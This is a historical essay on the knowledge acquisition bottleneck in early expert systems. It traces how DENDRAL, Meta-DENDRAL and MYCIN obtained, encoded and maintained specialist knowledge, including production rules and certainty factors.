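# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck in expert systems and the rise of knowledge engineering

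## Expert systems and the problem of supplying their knowledge

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge supplied by specialists. This knowledge is stored separately from the part of the program that reasons with it. American researchers wrote the earliest expert systems in the 1960s and 1970s, though people in the field disagreed about which came first. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, lists the contenders as DENDRAL, which works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements; MYCIN, which advises doctors on treating infections; and MACSYMA, which does mathematics for engineers and scientists.

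Someone had to find out how a specialist reached decisions, write that down in a notation a computer could process, and keep correcting it for as long as anyone used the program. This work was slow and expensive, and researchers came to call the difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The term implies that the supply of knowledge, rather than reasoning methods or hardware, limits expert systems.

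### From general methods to specific knowledge

Expert systems were partly a reaction to a leading hope of artificial intelligence in the late 1950s, that a single method would work on any problem. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already helped to write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) then described a more ambitious successor, the General Problem Solver. A user specified the objects in a puzzle, the moves allowed and what counted as a solution. The program compared the present position with the goal, picked a difference, and searched for a move that would reduce it. If that move was not yet possible, making it possible became the next goal. The procedure is not specific to any subject, so it applies equally to a proof in logic and to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of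 discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

As problems get more complex, the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially, and a method that assumes nothing about the subject has few ways to narrow the search. Newell wrote in 1969 that a method's generality and power are inversely related, since each added condition in a problem statement gives the solver something more to exploit. He still pursued generality. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), after the first programs he worked increasingly on their limitations and inflexibility and, in his last decade, on a general system called Soar.

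A group at Stanford University took the opposite approach with a program called DENDRAL. The group's leaders included the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. DENDRAL's input came mainly from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up molecules with an electron beam and records the masses of the fragments. The program had two general parts. One generated every chemically plausible structure for a formula, and the other predicted the spectrum of each structure so that the program could compare it with the measured one. For larger molecules, the first part produced too many candidates and the second took too long to process each one. The group therefore added rules of thumb for particular chemical families, which the program used to infer pieces of the structure from the spectrum before the search began.

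In 1971 Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg estimated in *On Generality and Problem Solving* that, for amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, the specialised methods in their own program, DENDRAL, ran up to thirty thousand times faster than its most general methods. The estimate covers only that family and compares two ways of running DENDRAL, not DENDRAL with a rival. The gain was also limited to the areas of chemistry the rules covered. The program matched the best human chemists in some families but, by its builders' own account, performed like a novice or worse in most of chemistry.

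Feigenbaum and colleagues concluded that giving the program another set of rules of thumb was perhaps the easy part, and that the significant problem was learning how to acquire such rules. Two decades later, *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) described the project's strategy in similar terms, as getting performance from detailed knowledge of the task and generality from automating the acquisition of that knowledge. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) generalized this experience into the knowledge principle, which holds that performance comes mainly from specific knowledge and only secondarily from the inference method.

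### The parts of an expert system

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, require only that an expert system apply "substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, has stricter criteria, requiring a useful task, high performance, and reasoning that a person familiar with the problem can follow. The last requirement excludes many good numerical programs, because their users learn little from going back over the algebra.

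The usual solution is to divide the program in two. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of the field, and the inference engine is a general program that applies them to the case at hand. An early version of DENDRAL lacked this division. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, carbon's atomic weight of 12 was written into the code of a function called WEIGHT, which somebody had to rewrite whenever a new element or isotope turned up. Once the programmers moved such facts into a table that the function could consult, adding an element became trivial. The division is not always sharp (in MACSYMA, Buchanan remarks, nearly all the knowledge is in the methods), but where it holds, removing the domain knowledge leaves a shell that other people can fill with knowledge of another field. Shadbolt describes the first well-known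 shell, EMYCIN, as MYCIN without its medical knowledge.

Most early knowledge bases consisted largely of production rules, which are if-then statements that specify a conclusion or action for when their conditions hold. The idea goes back to the logician Emil Post, who proposed production systems in 1943 as a general way of describing computation. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe the basic production system as a set of rules, a store of symbols describing the current situation, and an interpreter that repeatedly picks a rule that fits the situation and carries it out.

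They also say that rules work well in a subject such as clinical medicine, which breaks up naturally into separate rules because it has many separate situations and no compact theory covering them. Much of physics does not break up this way, because a few principles explain most of it. The fields that suited the technique were therefore often ones in which nobody could derive the knowledge from first principles, so it had to come from people with experience.

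### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Three invented rules about a houseplant are enough to show an inference engine at work.

- **Rule 1.** If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the roots lack air.
- **Rule 2.** If the roots lack air and the pot has no drainage hole, then the plant needs a new pot.
- **Rule 3.** If there is fine webbing under the leaves, then the plant has spider mites.

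Forward chaining runs from data to conclusions. Suppose the owner types in four observations: yellow leaves, wet soil, no drainage hole, and webbing under the leaves. The engine compares the if-part of each rule with these facts. Rule 1 fits, so the engine adds a fifth fact, that the roots lack air. Rule 2 could not apply earlier because nobody had observed the state of the roots. Both its conditions now hold, so the engine concludes that the plant needs a new pot. Rule 3 also fits, so the engine concludes that the plant has spider mites. The engine then stops because no rule can add anything. It has drawn every conclusion the data allow, including one about mites that may not have interested the owner.

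Backward chaining runs from a goal to the data it needs. This time the owner enters no observations and asks only whether the plant needs a new pot. The engine searches for a rule whose then-part answers that question and finds Rule 2, which has two conditions. The first, that the roots lack air, becomes a new goal, which Rule 1 could establish. No rule concludes anything about the colour of leaves or the wetness of soil, so the engine asks the owner whether the leaves are yellow and whether the soil is wet. The owner answers yes to both, so the engine returns to Rule 2 and asks about the drainage hole. The owner answers that there is none, and the engine concludes that the plant needs a new pot. It never asks about webbing, because Rule 3 has no bearing on the goal. If the owner had answered that the soil was dry, the engine would have abandoned this line of reasoning without asking about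 the hole.

Both runs use the same rules and justify the same conclusion about the pot, but the program behaves differently in each. MYCIN mainly chained backwards, and for that reason *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the 1984 book, calls it an evidence-gathering program. Backward chaining suits a consultation, where obtaining each fact takes a question or a laboratory test. R1, a program that worked out which components a customer's computer order required, chained forwards, which is the natural direction when the order is already available.

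Real rules are messier than these. MYCIN had hundreds of them, with certainty factors, which are numbers for how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. But the machinery was never much harder to understand than this, which is one reason attention moved so quickly to the contents of the rules.

### The expert and the engineer

The domain expert is the person whose knowledge the system should hold. Buchanan thought it impossible, almost by definition, for a programmer to skip this person and copy the rules out of a textbook, because what separates experts from novices includes knowledge that nobody has published. Feigenbaum went further. He wrote that much of an expert's knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice, and that it stays private because the expert is unable to state it, even when quite willing to. "He knows more than he is aware of knowing," Feigenbaum wrote. Knowledge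 that a person uses but cannot readily put into words is commonly called tacit knowledge.

Feigenbaum thought a second person could still uncover this knowledge by painstaking analysis, provided the expert was working on a large number of specific problems rather than talking about the field in general. That second person is the knowledge engineer, who draws knowledge from the domain expert and puts it into a form the program can use. The engineer explains to the expert how the program represents things and reasons with them, and translates the expert's answers into that framework. In Buchanan's description, a good engineer also interprets the answers, offers analogies and thinks up counter-examples.

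The arrangement has an inherent weakness because the engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert does. *Knowledge Engineering* notes one effect, which is that the vocabulary experts use with novices is probably too limited for solving hard problems. An expert who simplifies for the engineer may therefore leave out essential knowledge.

### Elicitation, encoding and maintenance

Knowledge acquisition is the transfer of problem-solving knowledge from a source into a program. The source can be a textbook or a set of recorded cases, but in early systems it was usually a person. The transfer has three parts, which fail in different ways.

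Elicitation means getting the domain expert to reveal what he or she knows. An experienced grower asked for the houseplant rules may recite Rule 1 from habit, but in practice diagnose the problem by lifting the pot and feeling that it is too heavy. Engineers won't learn that she uses the pot's weight unless they watch her do it.

Encoding means turning what the expert has said into rules or other formal structures. A term like "wet" needs a definition that a stranger can apply, and "too heavy" needs a comparison with something. Some of what the expert says will fit the notation badly, which Buchanan regarded as inevitable once a project had committed to one framework. He observed that a clever programmer can always find a way to make an awkward item fit, but that a knowledge base full of such workarounds soon becomes unmanageable.

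Maintenance means correcting and extending the knowledge base after it is in use. Suppose shops begin to sell self-watering pots, which have a reservoir and no drainage hole. Rule 2 would then classify some good pots as bad. Somebody has to notice the error, add a condition to the rule, and check that the change has not made correct advice wrong. Medicine changes in this way all the time, with new drugs, newly discovered organisms and new measuring devices. Buchanan expected that maintaining a large knowledge base would be just as hard as building it.

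Writers have used the word "bottleneck" for different tasks among these. *Knowledge Engineering* uses it for encoding, or putting knowledge into a program, and gives the WEIGHT function as its first illustration. *Learning Linear Causal Models* uses "knowledge bottleneck" for the difficulties of elicitation, or interviewing and testing experts, and adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. Buchanan made the corresponding claim about maintenance without using the word. He argued that an expert system could cover only a narrow slice of a field because nobody had efficient means of building *and maintaining* large knowledge bases.

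Figures from the period show that building a knowledge base was slow, but not how the time was divided among getting experts to explain themselves, finding a notation for what they said, and repairing rules that had looked right when written. Buchanan reports an estimate by Donald Michie, a British researcher, that the knowledge base of his own system grew by about two rules a week once errors had been corrected. At that pace, five hundred rules would take nearly five years. INTERNIST, the most ambitious medical system of the time, covered about 500 diseases, which had taken a senior physician working full time, with several colleagues and students, more than ten years.

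The difference matters because a remedy for one difficulty can leave another unsolved. A better rule editor is little help when an expert cannot explain what she does. A program that derives rules from old cases may spare her the interviews, but somebody still has to revise the rules when the pots change. What exactly was scarce, and did the remedies people tried address it?

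## DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL, 1965–1977

DENDRAL grew out of the separate interests of two researchers at Stanford in 1965. Feigenbaum wanted a real scientific problem on which to study how people get from data to hypotheses. Lederberg was involved in plans to send a mass spectrometer to Mars to look for signs of life, and he wanted a way to identify compounds not listed in any library. According to Lindsay and colleagues, Lederberg suggested that they try to work out the structures of molecules from their mass spectra. DENDRAL never went to Mars because the designers of the 1975 Viking mission had to settle the mission's equipment by 1970, when no computer fit for space was powerful enough to run the program.

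### From a spectrum to a structure

A chemical formula gives the number of atoms of each kind in a molecule, but not how they are joined. Molecules with the same formula but different arrangements are called isomers. They can have quite different properties, so chemists need to know which isomer they have.

A mass spectrometer gives only indirect evidence of a molecule's structure. It breaks molecules into fragments, many of them electrically charged, and a magnetic field sorts the charged fragments by bending the paths of light ones more than those of heavy ones. The output is a bar graph with a peak at each mass, and the height of a peak depends on how many fragments had that mass. Working out the structure from the graph is hard because the molecules in a sample do not all break in the same place, the fragments may break again, and two different breaks can yield the same mass. A chemist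 can use theory to predict roughly which peaks a known structure will produce, but there is no calculation that derives the structure from the peaks.

DENDRAL tackled the problem in three stages: plan, generate and test. As a simple example, suppose a molecule has the formula C₆H₁₂O, which gives it a mass of 100, and its spectrum has strong peaks at 57 and 71.

In the planning stage, the program looks for patterns that specialists associate with particular pieces of structure. A ketone, for example, has a C=O group, a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom, between two other carbon atoms. Ketones tend to break on one side or the other of this group, which has a mass of 28 and can stay with either part. The masses 57 and 71 add up to 128, which is 28 more than the whole molecule, as they should if both fragments include the group. The peaks therefore suggest a ketone with two carbon atoms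 on one side of the group and three on the other. The planner puts pieces that must be present on a list called GOODLIST and pieces that the spectrum rules out on another called BADLIST.

The generator then builds every structure that fits the formula, the two lists and the rules about how many bonds each kind of atom can form. Lederberg had devised a notation that gives each structure exactly one name, and the generator uses it to avoid missing a structure or producing one twice. Six ketones have the formula C₆H₁₂O, but only two match the plan. These two differ in whether the three-carbon group is attached by its end or its middle.

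In the testing stage, the program chooses between these two candidates by predicting the spectrum of each from rules about fragmentation and comparing the predictions with the measured spectrum. One rule describes the McLafferty rearrangement, in which a hydrogen atom moves to the oxygen from the third carbon along the chain and the chain then breaks between its first and second carbons. In the straight-chain candidate, this removes a piece of mass 28 and leaves a fragment of mass 72. The branched candidate has no third carbon in line, so the program predicts no such peak. If the measured spectrum has a peak at 72, the straight chain ranks first.

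Applying all the chemistry during planning, before the generator has built anything, would take less computation. But rules about fragmentation usually need a complete structure to work on, and some tests take too much computation to run on more than a few candidates. Working from complete candidates also reduced the amount of data the program had to process, because it needed the data mainly to check them. In a typical analysis it processed about 25 of some 250 data points.

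Larger molecules have far more possible structures. Feigenbaum describes an amine with 20 carbon atoms for which knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left over 1.25 million plausible structures. The group added data from proton nuclear magnetic resonance and a simple theory for interpreting them. This technique measures how hydrogen atoms in a magnetic field respond to radio waves, which gives clues about the atoms around them. The program inferred a few more constraints, which left only the correct structure. According to Feigenbaum, the same thing happened dozens of times in later analyses. He uses the case to show how much a single extra source of knowledge can do. However, the program also gained new measurements, so the case does not show how much each contributed.

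### From code to tables to rules

The function WEIGHT was typical of DENDRAL's early code, in which the programmers wrote chemistry directly into LISP code. They often had to change such code. The programs had to fit into 64K of memory, so the group included only the facts it expected them to need. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that new test cases often revealed missing facts.

Atomic weights fit in a table, but knowledge of how molecules break is harder to tabulate because it comes with conditions. The first version of the predictor, the program that handled the testing stage, avoided most of these conditions by assuming that every breakable bond would break, one at a time. This was close to correct for amino acids, the first family the group studied, but not for others, so the program needed new chemical knowledge for each new family. By around 1967 the group was adding knowledge so quickly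 that Feigenbaum later wrote of the program's "imminent ossification", meaning that it would soon have been too rigid to change.

The group responded by separating the chemistry from the routines that used it. In the planner, the theory went into a table, so a programmer could change it by editing an entry. In the late 1960s Buchanan also rewrote the predictor, which had been a set of procedures, as production rules. The if-part of each rule describes a piece of molecular structure, and the then-part describes what happens to it in the spectrometer. A rule for the example above might be that if a molecule contains a C=O group between two carbon atoms, the bond on either side of the group breaks. The predictor starts with a list containing only the whole molecule, applies every rule that fits, and adds the resulting fragments to the end of the list. It then does the same with each fragment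 until it reaches the end of the list or a set limit on how many times a fragment can break again.

Feigenbaum wanted each rule to state a piece of chemistry that would make sense to a chemist on its own. He reports that in later years chemists made most of the additions to the knowledge base. In nine years the group had to do major reprogramming only once, when it replaced the generator with one that could handle molecules containing rings.

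Much of DENDRAL's knowledge was never written as rules, though. The then-parts of the predictor's rules called LISP functions, so adding a new kind of chemical process could still require a programmer. The generator remained an algorithm, which Lindsay and colleagues regard as specialised knowledge that nobody could readily write as production rules. A later critique of the project's reputation, *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, points out that even in the programs that had rules, the code for creating and using them was often a small part of the total. Most of the code handled tasks such as running the user interface, editing structures and matching one structure against another.

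### The chemist and the programmer

Lederberg supplied the first chemistry himself. Once the program worked, he showed it to Carl Djerassi, an internationally known mass spectrometrist at Stanford. Djerassi saw how stupid the program was, but also that it ran, which raised the obvious question of what knowledge he had that it lacked. He assigned people from his laboratory to help, in particular Alan Duffield, who worked with Buchanan almost daily.

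*Understanding the Processes of Scientific Inference in the Context of Organic Chemistry* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) gives a condensed account of several such sessions. A chemist and a programmer sit at a teletype and try to teach the predictor about ketones. The programmer asks what makes a molecule a ketone, and the chemist answers that it is the C=O group. The programmer writes down three molecules that fit this answer. The chemist sees at once that the third, which has a hydrogen atom on one side of the group, is an aldehyde, not a ketone. They correct the definition to require a carbon atom on each side. The chemist already knew this requirement, but it came out only after the chemist saw a wrong example.

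The chemist then lists three processes that dominate in ketones. The first two are easy to program. The molecule breaks beside the C=O group, and the resulting fragment later loses that group, which turns a fragment of mass 57 into one of mass 29. The third is the McLafferty rearrangement, which the chemist describes as "beta cleavage with migration of the gamma hydrogen". The programmer cannot follow this and asks to go through it step by step. The chemist replies that nobody can really say what the sequence of events is, only that an ion of mass 100 produces one of mass 72, and that the rearrangement is one way to explain how. The programmer leaves with a sheet of sketches and cryptic notes. He knows he will get the rules wrong the first time, but expects the chemist to find it easier to correct specific errors than to explain everything at once.

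At the next session the program predicts a double rearrangement instead of a single one. It takes them a long time to trace this to a basic misunderstanding by the programmer and some errors in his code. Meanwhile the chemist has reread the literature on ketones and remembered two things he had left out. The first is that the break beside the C=O group gives a stronger peak when the larger of the two side chains comes off. He states this as a general principle and the programmer agrees to put it in, but within a few months poor results show that size is not the only factor. The second is that a McLafferty peak usually comes with another peak one mass unit higher, though the chemist cannot say where the extra mass comes from. The programmer suggests adding the extra peak every time, at the point where the program identifies the rearrangement, because only one function can tell when a peak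 comes from it.

Buchanan and colleagues already used the word "bottlenecks" for this work in 1969. They found it difficult because information passed from the chemist to the program more slowly than they wanted, and because the theory was less well defined than they had hoped. No textbook contained an organised theory of mass spectrometry. The existing knowledge was a collection of principles with special rules for the exceptions, much like advice on playing chess. Some of the knowledge the interviews were meant to collect therefore did not yet exist in a usable form, and better questions could not have extracted it. Lindsay and colleagues note that the effort to spell it out was useful to chemists too.

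According to the same account, the tables changed how the two people spent their time. While the theory was embedded in functions, they spent most of it programming. With a table, they could try many versions in a session of one or two hours, most of which the chemist spent deciding how to change the rules. Encoding the rules had become easier, which left the harder problem of what the rules should be. A maintenance problem also remained, because the planner and the predictor held separate versions of the theory and the group could only hope that they were compatible. Lindsay and colleagues estimated that putting the necessary knowledge into DENDRAL took thousands of hours.

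### How DENDRAL compared with chemists

In July 1969 Djerassi gave his graduate seminar three problems of the kind DENDRAL solved. The students received the same information as the program: a spectrum, the formula and the fact that the molecule had no rings.

| Problem | DENDRAL | Graduate students | Postdoctoral fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Correct | One correct, one close | Close |
| Second | Correct | Two had the answer among two and four candidates | Missed it |
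| Third | Missed it | No success reported | Had the answer in a pair of candidates |

The program took two to five minutes on each problem, and the chemists took fifteen to forty. Buchanan and colleagues call this a small experiment. From its results and their own observations, mass spectrometrists whom the paper describes as "admittedly sympathetic" judged the program to be as good as graduate students and postdoctoral fellows at its limited task.

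In 1977 Feigenbaum went further, writing that the program was usually much faster than human experts, and also more accurate, in the families for which it had specialist knowledge. He based this on thousands of runs but described no controlled comparison. In 1993 Lindsay and colleagues, who included Feigenbaum, wrote only that the full program had rivalled non-expert chemists, again in families it had knowledge of. The later, lower rating is more credible because the people who made it had good reason to be generous.

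*Dendral and Meta-Dendral* objects to the contests themselves. A chemist normally knows where a sample came from and how it was isolated, and uses this to interpret the spectrum. Giving the people and the program the same information made the contests even, but it deprived the people of much of the information they were good at using.

DENDRAL had a clearer advantage in listing possible structures. CONGEN, a later version of the generator, let chemists enter their own constraints and then produced every structure that satisfied them. In one demonstration, a compound's formula and nine other facts about it left 47 structures. Feigenbaum thought no person matched the program at this task. When the group ran the constraints from about a dozen published papers through DENDRAL, it often found structures the chemists had not mentioned. Yet in all but one case, further experiments showed that the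 chemist's answer had been right. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the chemists may have relied on knowledge they had not reported, or that DENDRAL's notation could not easily express.

The group studied amino acids first, then ketones, ethers, alcohols and amines, and later steroids such as estrogens. The early generator could handle only molecules without rings, which explains part of this order. Otherwise, according to Feigenbaum, the program had specialist knowledge of the families that interested its chemist collaborators. The chemist in the 1969 dialogue opens by saying, "El Supremo and the rest want us to work on ketones". Each family took many hours of a specialist's time, and specialists preferred to spend those hours on compounds they were already studying. The computer scientists also wrote ordinary utility programs for the chemists, because they needed to offer something in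 return. DENDRAL could in principle have covered other families if someone had wanted to supply the knowledge.

Few chemists used the program. *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* reports that a search for published applications of CONGEN found only about eight. Chemists often needed only the general type of a compound, such as a pollutant, and not its exact structure. Those who studied natural products might meet three or four new compounds a year, and they enjoyed working out the structures themselves. Lindsay and colleagues add that CONGEN helped most when it left between a dozen and a hundred candidates. With fewer, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and with a thousand or more, the problem was still unsolved. More rules would not have changed what chemists wanted from a computer, so the supply of knowledge was not the only limit on DENDRAL.

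### Meta-DENDRAL

The group also tried to get rules without interviewing anyone. Feigenbaum, whose 1977 paper became a founding statement of knowledge engineering, writes that the group started Meta-DENDRAL because it had long been interested in how scientists form theories and because it had recognised that acquiring domain knowledge was "the bottleneck problem" in building practical programs. DENDRAL used rules to infer an unknown structure from a spectrum. Meta-DENDRAL took spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew and looked for rules connecting the spectra to the structures.

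Its first part, INTSUM, interprets each peak in each spectrum as the result of one or more possible breaks. The interpretation is often ambiguous. In the straight-chain ketone described earlier, a peak at 43 could come from the three-carbon chain breaking off directly, or from the fragment of mass 71 losing its C=O group. INTSUM therefore adds up the evidence for each kind of break across all the molecules.

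RULEGEN then searches for rules that might explain this evidence. It begins with the most general rule possible, that any bond in any molecule breaks, and adds detail one level at a time. It might require the bond to join two carbon atoms, and then require one of them to have a double bond to oxygen, which would give the rule about breaks beside the C=O group. RULEGEN abandons a line of search when it finds no supporting evidence, and stops adding detail when a rule applies to too few molecules.

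RULEGEN looks only for evidence in favour of a rule, so some of the rules it produces also make false predictions. The last part, RULEMOD, takes the evidence against each rule into account. It narrows rules to exclude false predictions, broadens others where doing so keeps their supporting evidence, merges rules that rest on the same evidence, and removes redundant ones.

In some tests Meta-DENDRAL recreated rule sets the group had earlier obtained from its experts. These tests let the group check the program against known good answers, but they produced no new chemistry. A harder test used a family of complex ring-containing molecules whose behaviour in the spectrometer chemists did not yet fully understand. The program found a set of rules for each subfamily, experts judged the rules excellent, and Buchanan, Smith and colleagues published them in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*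 in 1976.

*Dendral and Meta-Dendral* nevertheless denies that the program ever derived new knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the 1976 publication if new knowledge means rules that chemists had not previously stated. The paper's more specific complaint is about the rules' usefulness. They applied only within well-defined chemical classes, so they were no help with a compound of unknown type. They also described processes for which the sample molecules gave general evidence, and a process that occurs in most members of a family does little to distinguish them. Feigenbaum's evidence shows that the rules were good chemistry, but not that they helped anyone identify compounds better.

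Meta-DENDRAL also depended on knowledge that people had prepared. Its rules had the same form as DENDRAL's, with a piece of molecular structure on one side and a fragmentation on the other, and the group had developed the language for expressing them through years of work with chemists. The program could combine the language's terms in new ways, but it could find only rules that the language could express. Users could add constraints to steer it towards the kinds of rules they wanted. These might resemble the constraints in DENDRAL's own general theory of fragmentation, which ruled out breaking double bonds and allowed no more than two hydrogen atoms to move between fragments.

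Meta-DENDRAL also needed spectra from molecules with known structures. Chemists had to have determined those structures by other means and measured enough related molecules for a pattern to show. The program had no data to learn from if nobody had studied a family of molecules. Later rule-induction programs also needed solved cases.

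## MYCIN and TEIRESIAS, 1972–1979

In 1972, researchers at Stanford began MYCIN, a program for advising doctors on infections, and they got its rules mainly from physicians. They considered having a program derive rules from recorded cases, as Meta-DENDRAL did, but lacked the resources to try it, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984).

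Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had discovered artificial intelligence in a computer science course, built MYCIN with Buchanan and two Stanford physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* traces the idea to a plan for software that would check antibiotic prescriptions and warn doctors about unsuitable ones. The group soon realised that such software would need a specialist's knowledge of the drugs and could use it to give advice as well. In its first grant application, in October 1973, the group proposed that MYCIN would recommend treatment, explain its reasoning, and let specialists teach it their own rules, which would have made a knowledge engineer unnecessary if specialists had been able to do it alone.

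### Treating an infection before identifying it

MYCIN began with bacteremia, the presence of bacteria in the blood, and later took on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat both before they know the cause. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) explain in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* that a sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or more. The doctor in charge may also be a specialist in another field, such as a cardiologist whose patient develops an infection after heart surgery. There was evidence that doctors prescribed antibiotics badly. In one year around that time, a quarter of Americans received penicillin, and almost 90 per cent of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

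MYCIN first listed the organisms that might be responsible for an infection and then chose drugs to cover them, so its diagnosis could be fairly imprecise without making the treatment wrong. In a sample consultation from the same paper, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a rod-shaped, gram-negative bacterium in his blood. Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a violet dye that laboratories use to sort bacteria. MYCIN lists six possible organisms and recommends two drugs that together cover all six.

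### From a doctor's sentence to a stored rule

*Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a dialogue from the 1974 version of MYCIN in which a user adds a rule about bacteroides, a type of bacterium that lives in the gut. The user types NR, for "new rule", and MYCIN labels the rule RULE200. The user enters four conditions in English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), it came from the blood, and it probably entered the body through the gastrointestinal tract. The conclusion is that the organism is probably a bacteroides. MYCIN prompts the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user enters 9.

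MYCIN translates the rule into the programming language LISP and then back into English for the user to check. The rule now has five conditions instead of four, because MYCIN treats the organism's stain and its shape as separate attributes. "Probably" has become "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)". The user approves this version, and the rule becomes part of the knowledge base.

Davis and colleagues show the stored form of a similar rule about bacteroides. It shares with RULE200 a condition about the GI tract, which is stored as (SAME CNTXT PORTAL GI). The function SAME tests whether an attribute has a given value. CNTXT stands for the organism under consideration, PORTAL is the attribute (the organism's portal of entry), and GI is the required value. The rule's conclusion is (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENT BACTEROIDES TALLY .7). TALLY is the certainty of the rule's conditions, which MYCIN multiplies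 by 0.7 to get the certainty of the conclusion.

Entering RULE200 was easy because programmers had already supplied its vocabulary. By 1975 the vocabulary consisted of 24 functions like SAME and about 80 attributes. A doctor who wanted to express a new kind of knowledge often had to wait for somebody to change the program.

### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had no numbers for uncertainty. But Cohen and Axline used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to" when describing their reasoning, so MYCIN needed a way to represent and combine partial evidence. Standard probability theory would have required more numbers than the doctors could supply, so Shortliffe and Buchanan asked them for one number per conclusion, the certainty factor.

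A certainty factor lies between −1 and 1 and measures how much a rule's conditions, if true, should raise or lower belief in its conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work* relates positive factors to probability with the formula

CF = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)]

where P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. If the evidence raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, it removes 0.4 of the remaining 0.8 of doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.5. The formula is only an approximation of what the doctors' numbers meant.

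In the sample consultation, the user is only 6 out of 10 certain that the organism entered through the GI tract. MYCIN takes the certainty of the least certain condition as the certainty of them all, so the bacteroides rule contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Suppose that another rule also supports bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.5. For two supporting rules with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is

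X + Y(1 − X)

which gives 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.71. The additional rule removes half of the doubt that remained. The order of the rules makes no difference, and further supporting rules bring the total closer to 1 without passing it.

MYCIN also treated a condition as unknown unless its certainty was above 0.2, which saved users from answering questions about very unlikely possibilities. But this threshold worked badly with MYCIN's original method for handling contrary evidence, which subtracted the total against a conclusion from the total for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just low enough for MYCIN to ignore it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that this sometimes led to wrong inferences. From about 1977, MYCIN divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. In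 this example, that means dividing 0.199 by 0.2, which gives 0.995.

The theory behind certainty factors was weak. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. The doctors' numbers also mixed likelihood with danger. For example, a rule about burned patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas* partly because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. *Major Lessons from This Work* accepts that the attempt to justify certainty factors from probability theory was flawed and calls them heuristics. They still became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

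### The six-step loop

Once the group had settled on a vocabulary and a general approach, its work with the doctors usually followed a loop, which *Knowledge Engineering* sets out in six steps:

1. The expert tells the knowledge engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the knowledge base.
3. The engineer runs some old cases to check that the edits have done no harm.
4. If they have, the engineer discusses the problem with the expert and they go back to step 1.
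5. The expert tries the program on new cases until it makes a mistake.
6. If it handles a substantial number of cases without one, they stop. Otherwise they go back to step 1.

The group thought the time this loop took was one of the main problems in building an expert system, and it wrote tools to speed up the loop. For instance, it kept a library of test cases that the computer could run overnight and a record of how each set of edits changed the advice. A small program also counted how often each rule succeeded. Of the rules that never did, a few covered rare situations and were worth keeping, but others had errors in their conditions.

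But much of the time went on work outside the loop, particularly in the early years. Programmers had to change the code so that MYCIN could run efficiently, or run at all, with new kinds of knowledge the doctors suggested. The group also spent a lot of time trying to understand how the doctors thought about infectious disease as a whole, and some time rethinking the program's approach. Better tools for editing and testing rules could not save this time.

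MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and between 450 and 500 in its final version. Work on the rules largely stopped after two or three years, so the system grew by an average of roughly two or three rules a week, which is close to Michie's estimate for his own system.

### Why the rules were not independent

The loop would have been simpler if an expert could have written each rule without looking at the others, as MYCIN's builders had assumed. They had also assumed that experts could ignore how the program chained rules and combined certainty factors. *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that both assumptions were wrong. Some doctors could not decide on a certainty factor until they had seen similar rules and judged whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker. Sometimes they also needed to know how a rule would affect the rest of a consultation.

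*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints e-mails that the group exchanged in February and March 1976, which show how this happened. Victor Yu, a physician, was writing the rules for meningitis. He wanted MYCIN to consider many small clinical clues, so he gave some rules certainty factors of only 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. None of these rules could pass the 0.2 threshold alone, but several together could. Two rules of 0.10 give 0.19, and a third brings the total to 0.27.

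Carli Scott, the project's first full-time employee, reported that Yu had set his scale by adjusting his numbers to suit the threshold and the combining formula. To do this, he had needed to understand details that experts were supposed to be able to ignore. After that, she wrote, he kept to the scale and did not change a rule's number just because he disliked the program's advice. If a case went wrong, he looked for missing information to add. Buchanan accepted that the rules worked but did not want Yu to depend on a formula that the group hoped to replace soon.

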